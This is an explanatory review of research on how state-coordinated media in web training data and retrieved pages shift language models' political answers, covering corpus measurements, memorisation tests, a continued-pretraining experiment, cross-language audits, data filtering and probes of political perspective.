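# Where State Propaganda Is Represented Inside Language Models

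## Claim, source and endorsement: the background

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from enormous collections of web pages, which include news that governments write, edit or direct. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, showed that such material shifts models' answers in the governments' favour. Their finding does not establish what the training text left inside the model. It could be a claim that the model treats as true, or a record of how a certain kind of speaker talks. The slant in the answers could also come from a habit that a developer added later.

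### One claim in four forms

Take the sentence "China is a democracy". The Chinese government makes this claim often, and at length in the State Council Information Office's *China: Democracy That Works* (2021), a white paper on what the Communist Party calls "whole-process people's democracy". A language model has to deal with the claim in at least four forms:

- an assertion: "China is a democracy."
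- a report: "Chinese state media say that China is a democracy."
- a denial: "China is not a democracy."
- the model's own answer, when a user asks "Is China a democracy?"

The assertion and the report share a claim, which is the content of the statement regardless of who makes it or whether it is true. The report adds an attribution, which identifies who makes the claim, so the report can be true even if the claim is false. The denial uses nearly the same words as the assertion but has the opposite content. The denial, too, has plenty of support in print. For example, the *Democracy Report 2026* from the V-Dem Institute, a research institute that rates political systems worldwide, lists China as a closed autocracy, its least democratic category.

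A model endorses a claim when it treats the claim as true rather than merely reporting that someone makes it. The wording of an answer does not always show which it is doing. "The government describes the country as a democracy" answers the question without endorsing the claim. A stricter test is whether the rest of the model's output reflects what the claim implies. The V-Dem Institute counts about 2.2 billion people living in democracies. China has more than 1.4 billion inhabitants, so a model that reasoned from the claim that China is a democracy should put the total at about 3.6 billion.

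Predicting text takes skill at all four forms and does not by itself require endorsing any of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

A language model estimates the probability of the next word or word fragment, given all those before it. A good predictor can give a high probability to the assertion of a claim after the opening lines of an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, and to the denial of the same claim after the opening lines of a V-Dem country report. These predictions do not conflict, because the contexts differ. Training reduces the error in predicting what the text contained, whether or not the text was correct.

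Shanahan and colleagues go further, arguing that even a confident answer is a performance. In their example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup names France as the reigning champions. A person who said this would be mistaken in good faith, but they argue that the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable person as of 2018, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" underneath. If that is right, "the model endorses the claim" can only be shorthand for something measurable, such as using the claim in further reasoning or representing it internally as it does ordinary facts.

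### Propaganda and state-coordinated media

Propaganda, loosely, is communication that aims to advance an agenda by shaping what an audience thinks. In English the word also implies disapproval. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, a philosophy paper, traces this negative sense through ordinary speech, philosophy and the social sciences, and argues that propaganda is political communication that is defective as a guide to belief. Other philosophers also apply the word to some legitimate public messages. The Chinese terms translated as "propaganda" are broader and milder.

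Falsehood does not distinguish propaganda from other speech either. Jason Stanley's 2015 book *How Propaganda Works* rejects the idea that propaganda has to be false. In a review, the philosopher Dan Zeman repeats the book's example "There are Muslims among us", which is strictly true but which a speaker can still use to spread fear.

The white paper on Chinese democracy shows that a state narrative can combine very different kinds of claim. The State Council Information Office counts 2.62 million deputies to people's congresses at the end of 2020, 94.5 percent of them at county and township level. An outsider could in principle check those numbers. The office also writes that China has no opposition parties and, in the next sentence, that this is not one-party rule. Whether that is true depends on what one-party rule means. It also sets a rule about who decides, maintaining that a country's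 own people, not outsiders, should judge whether the country is democratic, and it praises China's system as "a true democracy that works". Such a document can't be labelled true or false as a whole, and it is not obvious that even the sentence "China is a democracy" can be. The V-Dem Institute and the Chinese government could agree on every observable fact about Chinese elections and still disagree about that sentence, because they apply different standards. This is a problem for any experiment that sorts state narratives into true and false statements.

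Media can also promote a state's position by choosing which facts to stress, even when every sentence is accurate. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, note that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russian media stress who actually controls territory, while Ukrainian media stress who holds it under international law.

A term that refers only to a text's origin avoids most of these disputes. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or curates, wherever publishers later reprint it. Researchers can establish whether an article follows a government script by comparing texts, without first deciding whether it is false or manipulative. The definition includes reprints because so much of the material is republished. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026),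 Brandon Stewart, one of the study's authors, describes how the same phrasing spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

The related term "state media" classifies outlets rather than texts. Li and colleagues use it for any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including both the BBC and Russia's RT. They use State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets on seven levels of control according to their funding, ownership and editorial independence. Those grades also involve judgement. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from the independent side to the controlled side.

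Some developers do use the word "propaganda". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes filters against Russian state propaganda. Its reasoning is that Russian law suppresses competing views on certain topics, so Russian web text on those topics leans towards a single official view that does not reflect a free consensus.

### How a model processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give an equation for what each layer does. In simplified form, for layer number ℓ, it is:

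h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h is the vector at one token position. Each layer adds to the vector built up by earlier layers. Attn is the contribution of the attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. MLP is the contribution of the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately and often helps recall facts. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token.

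Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, so they change with every text. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Any effect of training on state media is stored in the weights, but researchers mostly look for it in the activations, where it appears when the model processes a relevant text.

Attention is especially important for attribution. In "Chinese state media say that China is a democracy", attention heads can carry information about the speaker forward to the word "democracy", so the activations there may encode both the claim and its attribution. In "China is a democracy, Chinese state media say", the activations at "democracy" cannot encode the attribution, because information in a text-generating transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

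Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict text, and the result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a speech by Barack Obama well requires a working model of Obama, and continuing a forum thread requires one of each participant. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to make the replies they prefer more likely. Developers use this stage to set the assistant's manner and what it will refuse, and can also use it to restrict what the assistant says about politics.

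### Reading and changing activations

Suppose a researcher runs two sets of articles through a model, one from state outlets and one from independent outlets, and saves the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell the two sets apart:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the text came from a state outlet.

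An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. A probe meant to detect state media may instead respond to the topic of the articles, or to stock phrases such as "masters of the country". Testing the probe on topics or datasets absent from its training catches some of these errors. Barez and colleagues also describe control tasks, in which the experimenter fits a second probe to randomly assigned labels. If the real probe scores 95 percent and the random one 90, most of the real probe's accuracy comes from the classifier rather than the model.

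There is a cruder way to get a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which a property appears to vary. One subtracts averages:

v = mean(h | state outlets) − mean(h | independent outlets)

The researcher can then intervene. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes the direction. With v scaled to length 1, the formula is:

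h′ = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the activation extends along v. After the subtraction, h′ · v equals zero, so the activation at that point has no component along v for later layers to use.

If the output changes as expected, the experiment supports the causal claim that the model uses what lies along v, which probing alone cannot do. The best-known example is refusal. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on requests it complied with from those on requests it refused, and found that intervening along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused.

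Interventions also have limitations. Even if an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the information, because copies may exist elsewhere in the network. Steering can alter several properties at once, and a direction found in one model or dataset may not work in another. All these formulas also assume that the property varies along a straight line. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions, so even if a linear probe finds nothing, the information may be present in a nonlinear form.

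### Where a narrative could live

One possibility is that the model represents a propaganda claim the same way it represents facts. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a dialogue system answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because its training text states this many times, in contexts where accuracy matters. If thousands of pages repeat a state narrative without attribution, the model could come to represent it in the same way.

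Another possibility is that the model has learned to reproduce the voice of a state newspaper, along with the claims that go with it, whenever the language or context makes such a speaker likely. Marks and colleagues cite a case of this kind of inference, in which a model further trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38. Both the names and the number fit a nineteenth-century speaker. A question in Chinese might similarly lead a model to answer in the voice of a state newspaper.

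The pattern could also be an output policy that post-training installs, so that the model praises, deflects or refuses when a certain subject comes up, whatever it represents about that subject. Such a policy is hard to separate cleanly from a voice. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly refines one character, the assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, a habit of deflecting questions about Beijing might just be one of that character's traits. One practical test is to check the base model, where a policy from post-training should be missing.

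The three answers lead to different expectations, some of which involve a truth probe, a linear probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones.

| | Probes | Steering and ablation | Answers in different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim represented as true | A truth probe groups the claim with accepted facts, whoever the speaker is | Moving the claim towards "false" changes the answer and also the conclusions that depend on it | Much the same everywhere, if the languages share one representation of the claim |
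| Voice | A probe can identify the speaker; the reading of a truth probe either varies with the speaker or stays at "false" throughout | Adding the speaker's direction changes tone, vocabulary and many claims together | Most favourable in the state's own language; a new framing in that same language can undo the effect |
| Output policy | The base model and the post-trained model represent the claim alike; a separate direction tracks deflecting or refusing | Removing that separate direction brings out a different answer | Depends on which languages the post-training covered |

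The language column is the easiest to test and probably the least decisive. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models answer questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The models may be adopting a different voice in each language, but the same gap could appear without any change of speaker if a model stores claims partly by language, or if its developer did most of the post-training in English.

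Steering results are similarly ambiguous. If adding a vector makes a model answer that China is a democracy, the vector might represent the truth of the claim, a speaker who would make it, or willingness to please. The experimenter has to run further checks, such as whether the model now also says that 3.6 billion people live in democracies, or whether it has started to write like a party newspaper on unrelated subjects.

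More than one answer can be true of the same model. It could represent the number of congress deputies as fact and praise whole-process democracy only when imitating a state newspaper. It could also decline to discuss opposition parties because its developer trained it to.

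## State media in training data and its effect on answers

Waight and colleagues ran six studies. They counted state-coordinated text in a public training corpus, looked for traces of it in commercial models, and trained a small model on it. They also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, first using their own questions and then real users' questions, and extended the comparison to 37 other countries. They think no single study is conclusive, but that state influence on the training data best explains the results of all six. The studies did not examine the models' activations.

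### How much state-coordinated text the corpora contain

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers study open corpora made from similar material. Waight's team used the Chinese part of CulturaX, which holds about 189 million documents. CulturaX is a cleaned multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The team compared the Chinese documents with two collections of state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

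To compare two documents, the team counted every sequence of five consecutive words in each and treated the counts as vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 0 if two documents share no five-word sequence, and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A value of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying between the documents or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

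By this measure, 3.1 million documents match, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Pages that mention football or the weather match at about the same rate, but for pages that name political leaders or institutions, the rate is 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. So a fairly large share of the Chinese-language text about Chinese politics that a model trains on is state-coordinated.

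Waight and colleagues also find 41 times as many matched documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's web address. That ratio probably overstates the difference, because CulturaX drops duplicates and may have kept another site's copy of a Wikipedia article instead of the original. When the team matched Wikipedia by its text as well, the ratio fell to about 12.

Many of the matched pages are composites of unrelated material that share only some passages with an official article, and most are not reprints. Only 12 percent of the matched pages come from known Chinese government or news sites, compared with 8 percent of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The sites with the most matches include the Xinhua news agency and the State Council, as well as a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The team thinks that the spread of standardised official language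 across the Chinese web explains more of the matches than the direct collection of scripted articles does.

An official phrase on a machine manufacturer's website usually appears without an attribution such as "state media say", so a model has little besides the wording to link it to the government. But the matching method can't distinguish asserting a claim from reporting it, so a Chinese-language article from abroad that quoted a scripted editorial at length to attack it would also count as a match.

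Li and colleagues counted by outlet instead. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries and 114 languages. They extracted them from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora that also derive from Common Crawl, by looking for the web addresses of known state outlets. About half of the 118 million are repeats of the same articles from different crawls. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters, and their percentages have several different denominators:

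| Share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64% | Chinese documents in CulturaX that match state-coordinated text | Waight and colleagues |
| 0.2% | Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 that come from state outlets | Li and colleagues |
| 17.8% | Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 that come from state outlets | Li and colleagues |
| 0.19% | English pages in the 2025 FineWeb crawl that come from state outlets | Li and colleagues |
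| 93% | Those English state media pages that come from government-controlled outlets | Li and colleagues |

The rise in the controlled share of English state media pages, from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent, overstates the growth of controlled outlets. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to about 0.18 percent of all English pages. Much of the rise to 93 percent came after mid-2024, when independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold. The dataset also applies 2025 grades of control to every year. With 2022 grades, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

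State media supply a large share of the pages in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in the corpus, and 58.5 percent of those come from government-controlled outlets, so about a tenth of all Uyghur pages come from government-controlled media. That figure covers every government that publishes in Uyghur, not only China's. State media also supply 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages and 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of the Nynorsk state media pages come from independent public broadcasting.

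The two counts for Chinese differ by a factor of eight, which is consistent with the teams' different counting methods. If only 12 percent of the matches in CulturaX are on known government or news sites, those matches make up about 0.2 percent of the corpus. This agrees with the figure from Li and colleagues, though perhaps partly by luck, because the corpora and lists of sites differ. Still, a count by outlet clearly misses most of the places where official wording appears.

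### Memorised phrases

Developers could have removed this material before training, so its presence in an open corpus does not prove that commercial models learned from it. To check, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if turning one into the other took few enough changes:

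(character insertions, deletions and substitutions) / (length of the longer text) < 0.4

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the general phrases. These percentages do not measure how much of the training data was state media. The team chose common and distinctive phrases because models memorise repeated text best. Earlier research that the team cites estimated that one mid-sized model could reproduce only about 1 percent of its training data.

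The team later repeated the test on models that were current when the paper appeared, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, a co-author, reports much higher rates of memorisation. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the team told the newer models, but not the older ones, to continue the text without comment, and also let the newer models write longer answers. These changes affect state and general phrases alike, and the newer models still complete state phrases at least as often as general ones.

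Memorisation is good evidence that a text was in a model's training data, but not that the model endorses it. For example, the team's general phrases include a notice from the Chinese portal Sina stating that publishing an article "does not imply endorsement of its views". A model completed this notice perfectly because it had stored wording that appears on a great many pages, which doesn't show that it holds a view about Sina's editorial responsibility.

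The same goes for the political phrases, some of which are not claims. A model also perfectly completed a party slogan calling on people to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", which is neither true nor false and so can't be believed. When a phrase does contain a claim, the first half given to the model is already official prose, so a model could complete every phrase perfectly and still answer "no" when a user asks whether China is a democracy. The test does show that the weights hold the exact wording of official texts, which a model would need in order to imitate them.

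### Further training on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes answers, one would ideally train two large models from scratch, with and without it. That would be too expensive, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese, and probably almost no Chinese state media. They made three versions with 64,000 training examples each:

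- news articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled the state-coordinated collections

They saved each version after every 6,400 examples and gave every saved copy the same short course of post-training in English, so that it could answer questions. Then they put 144 questions about China to it in Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. The result is a win rate:

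win rate = (questions on which the further-trained model's answer is more favourable) / 144

A rate of 0.5 means no change. After 6,400 scripted articles the rate was almost 0.8, so the new answer was the more favourable one on roughly 115 of the 144 questions. The rate does not measure how much more favourable the answers became or how many of them praised the government.

Individual answers could change substantially. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on other state news also answered no but described a hybrid system, and the version trained on general web pages still called China an autocratic state. The answers differed less on whether local elections in China are fair. Even the original model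 described them as fair to a certain extent, and the web-trained version described them as fair without qualification.

All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, including the ordinary web pages, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Chinese writers may on average be kinder to China than English-language writers are, and censorship has removed much of the criticism from Chinese web pages. The general sample was not free of state influence either, as the researchers acknowledge that their two collections catch only some of the state's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect influence. The model is less likely to have simply become more positive about everything, because answers about other countries changed much less.

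The comparison between scripted and other state news is more informative because both kinds cover similar subjects in the same years. Scripted news had the stronger effect. Differences in content may explain some of the gap, since the matching is fairly coarse, with topic categories as broad as "local politics". Consistent wording may also contribute. The researchers expect text to influence a model most when there is a lot of it and it expresses key ideas in the same words each time, and central scripts produce text like this.

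Every version of the model received the same post-training on general-purpose instructions, so nobody taught it a policy of praising or deflecting. For this model at least, the difference between the versions came from the articles alone, not from an output policy learned in post-training. The remaining explanations are the claim and the voice, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. The researchers did not test whether the model used its new answers in further reasoning, for instance by counting China's population among people who live in democracies.

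It is harder to say how well these results describe commercial training. The experiment trained the model on state media last, and recent examples usually affect a model more than earlier ones. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be mixed in among trillions of other words. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, the researchers advise caution for this reason. However, they got similar results with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and with a setting that trained fewer parameters.

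When the team translated the post-training instructions into Chinese without changing their content, the versions trained on state media differed less from the original. Perhaps a model trained to act as an assistant in Chinese is less likely to write like a newspaper. It is also possible that any further Chinese text would have diluted the articles' influence.

### Chinese questions, English questions

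If commercial models absorbed the same material, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In a preregistered test by Waight and colleagues, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. They read both answers in the same language, one of them translated, without knowing which was originally in Chinese. They picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

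With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. GPT-4o also showed a bigger gap than GPT-3.5. So the effect did not shrink as models grew. Several models were also more favourable in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

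The gap also appeared with real users' questions. The researchers used 822 Chinese-language prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also sorted a sample of WildChat's political conversations by type. Nearly half were requests to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and about 30 percent were requests for information or an opinion. Someone who requests an essay on the significance of "Chinese-style modernization" probably wants official language, so a favourable reply may just be a competent imitation of it.

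The team reran the comparison on nine newer models, and all nine were still more favourable about China in Chinese, according to *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website. But a small gap can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was more favourable in Chinese only 59 percent of the time because its English answers were already strongly favourable. It described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy" in English as well.

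To measure the level of favourability and not just the gap, the team fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise contests. It assigns each competitor a strength s such that:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Here each competitor was one model in one language, and it won a contest when the judges found its answer more favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* describes the method, which puts all nine models and both languages on a single scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of winning. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model is slanted in neither language or in both. Slant in both could come from a shared representation of the claim or equally from the developer's post-training, which is plausible for Chinese models trained to censor.

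### Thirty-seven countries

Because China could be a special case, Waight and colleagues looked for countries where at least 70 percent of a language's speakers live, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. They found 37 such countries whose languages current models could handle, including Norway and Turkmenistan, and asked models 4,941 questions about these countries' institutions and leaders, both in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

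The pattern held when the team measured media freedom with data from V-Dem instead of Reporters Without Borders, and largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison. It mostly disappeared when the same languages were used to ask about the United States, which suggests that these languages do not simply produce more favourable answers in general. For the newer models, Messing reports a very strong correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability across 38 countries. The rerun excludes questions that a model refused to answer, which *Cross-National Audit* puts at 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 but 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the DeepSeek results rest on a selected set of questions.

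The researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't identify the cause. Governments that control the press usually also censor the web and punish critics, so the national language may contain little criticism even where state outlets publish little. Many of these languages also have less text online, and developers may do less post-training in them. So press freedom could predict a model's answers well even if state media articles had only a modest effect. The Llama experiment shows that such articles can shift answers, but it covers one country, and the articles came at the end of training.

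A small additional study compared models' answers on vaccine schedules, which differ from country to country. The results suggested that institutions other than state media can also influence models, especially through languages spoken mainly in one country. So an answer that changes with the language is not by itself evidence of propaganda.

### Relative favourability and belief

Nearly all these results come from judging which of two answers reflects more positively on a country, institution or leader. An answer can win by being slightly less critical or by reporting someone else's praise, for example by adding that the government regards its system as democratic. The judges did not have to distinguish endorsement from attribution, so the figures do not measure how often a model asserted a state's claims as its own.

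What a shift in answers shows also depends on the question. Answering whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy requires a specific claim, even if people disagree about the definition. Many other questions are about the model's view of a leader, or whether that leader has done more good than harm. A shift in those answers reflects a change in attitude, which is hard to connect to any particular claim that the model might treat as true.

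Even if a model plainly answers in Chinese that China is a democracy and in English that it is not, it could still hold the claim as a fact, stored partly by language, rather than having no belief on the matter. Models are also inconsistent across languages about ordinary facts. Earlier research that Waight and colleagues cite found that a model's factual answers agree more between two languages when those languages share vocabulary, and that some regions of a model's weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages.

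The voice explanation works equally well, since most people who write about Chinese politics in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, live under its media controls. It also fits the friendlier answers about Russia and North Korea, since a writer for Chinese state media would probably be polite about both. But those answers could also come from a model that has absorbed favourable claims about all three countries.

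In the Llama experiment, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also shifted answers in other languages. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, and smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. This order follows the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese, not how likely the speaker is to be a mainland official. Writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters, and Japanese newspapers do not normally write like the Chinese Communist Party. If the model had tied the claims closely to a mainland official speaker, one might expect a smaller shift in traditional Chinese and Japanese.

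This is some evidence that propaganda is stored through shared words rather than as a neatly separated voice. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because Llama 2 was originally trained on so little Chinese. After further training on thousands of mainland articles, an official voice may have been almost the only one it had learned for text in Chinese characters. A large commercial model has been trained on plenty of Taiwanese and Japanese news and could represent the speakers separately. Keeping the language fixed while changing the implied speaker, or examining the activations, would give better evidence.

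### Text that a model reads when it answers

State media in training data affects a model's weights, but state media can also affect answers through retrieval. Many AI systems search the web when a user asks a question and give the model the pages they find along with the question. Retrieval changes the model's context but not its weights, so a slanted answer based on a retrieved article need not reflect anything the model learned about the subject in training.

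Li and colleagues tested retrieval with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to. They gave articles from WorldStateMedia to four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. In one condition, a question in a country's language came with articles from that country's state media only. In another, the articles came from the state media of all the countries that claim the territory.

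The researchers checked the answers against Wikipedia and measured how much more often a model agreed with it in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the languages of the other claimants. When the models read only one country's English-language state media, this difference rose above 100 percent, meaning more than twice as often, for two of the four models. English articles, which are written for foreign readers, made answers differ more between languages than articles in the countries' own languages did. Mixing the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages but no more accurate. Across 16 combinations of model and source, state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in eight and raised it in two, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight.

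State outlets may supply only 0.2 percent of English web pages, but they can make up a much larger share of the pages a search engine returns for a given question. On an obscure border dispute, the governments involved may have written most of what there is to find. Retrieval also makes attribution easier, because the system records which site a page came from and can pass this on to the model. During training, that information is often missing. Waight and colleagues describe the result of this loss as a kind of laundering, in which a government's message reaches the user as apparently neutral text.

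An audit of a finished product can confuse the effects of training data with those of web search. If a chatbot with web search gives a more favourable answer in Chinese, it may have found Chinese pages. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because the models answered from their weights alone, and the memorisation test also concerns stored text. These two are therefore more useful evidence about internal representation, although the comparisons of commercial models are closer to what people use.

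### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep state media out of training data. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, Russian state-controlled media spread falsehoods across the public web, and these then reach AI systems. Tilde first blocked web addresses using lists of sites banned by authorities in the EU. The bodies it credits include Latvia's media regulator.

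The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. This would be expected if official language spreads in Russia as it does in China, where nearly nine in ten matched documents were on sites outside the lists of government and news addresses. Tilde then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with a topic model, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. It deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which held about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

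The loss in volume was small, and Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, the fifth most of any language. The loss in coverage is probably more serious, because a topic model groups texts by subject, not by the position they take. The deleted clusters would have included exiled Russian journalists' writing about the war and historians' writing about Stalin, along with the propaganda. A model trained this way also sees fewer examples of what Russian state media typically say, which could make it worse at recognising their claims when a user pastes one in.

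The model still learns views on the deleted subjects, including the war, from its data in other languages, which includes 26.6 billion tokens of Ukrainian. If learning spreads between languages that share tokens, as it did in the Llama experiment, the model's answers in Russian may draw heavily on Ukrainian and Bulgarian text. Ukraine's government also has state media, so the filter may partly replace one side's account of the war with the other's.

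## Probing and steering political perspective

If a model has learned to associate propaganda with a certain kind of speaker, its activations should vary with the speaker even when the language stays the same. Researchers have looked for this mostly in American politics, where voting records give an independent measure of each politician's position. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) introduced the method that several later studies adapt.

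### Predicting votes from a name

Kim and colleagues used three chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. They asked each model to generate a statement by a named politician and began the reply for it with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They saved the activations at that point, before the model had written any of the statement. They did this for the president and everyone who served in Congress between 2019 and 2021, 552 people in total.

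Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, and the researchers fitted a separate linear probe to each of the 1,024 heads. The probes had to predict a number, not a yes-or-no label, so they used ridge regression. It predicts a politician's score y from the head's activation x as θ · x, and chooses the weights θ to minimise:

Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise a small set of examples. The scores came from DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure in political science that places lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes.

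The researchers fitted each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They compared the predicted and true rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama 2 (layer 15), 0.846 in Mistral (layer 16) and 0.861 in Vicuna (layer 24), and many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better than linear ones.

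This is a good fit, but much of it could come from knowing each politician's party. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, notes that the scores correlate strongly with party. If the two parties were equal in size and their scores didn't overlap, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ranked members at random within each one would reach 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would take only a moderate ability to tell centrists from hardliners.

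Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2 and two newer models, and added a European version and a task with no political content. The table shows the correlation for the best head:

| Prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by a member of the US Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Write a statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
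| Reverse the letters in the name of a member of the US Congress | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Even when the task was to reverse the letters in a politician's name, which doesn't require speaking for anyone, the model's activations predicted that politician's votes about as well as party alone would. So a probe of this kind partly detects information the model has stored about a person, which it may have learned from an encyclopedia, and not only the perspective it is about to write from.

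The European results were weaker. The age of the data does not explain this, because the European politicians served from 1999 to 2004 and probes for members of Congress from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions European politicians less often. If so, a model may also represent the position of a provincial Chinese newspaper less clearly than that of a US senator. However, the heads that predicted best were largely the same for both legislatures, so the models may represent political position in a partly general way.

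### From politicians to news outlets and anonymous text

In the test closest to state media, Kim and colleagues took 400 American news outlets and had the models begin a sentence with "[OUTLET] reported that". They applied the probes fitted to politicians without refitting them. The average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated with politically balanced panels' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. So a direction learned from senators' votes also roughly ranks newspapers and broadcasters by slant. But the prompt names the outlet, and a model could have learned that Fox News is conservative from other people's descriptions of it.

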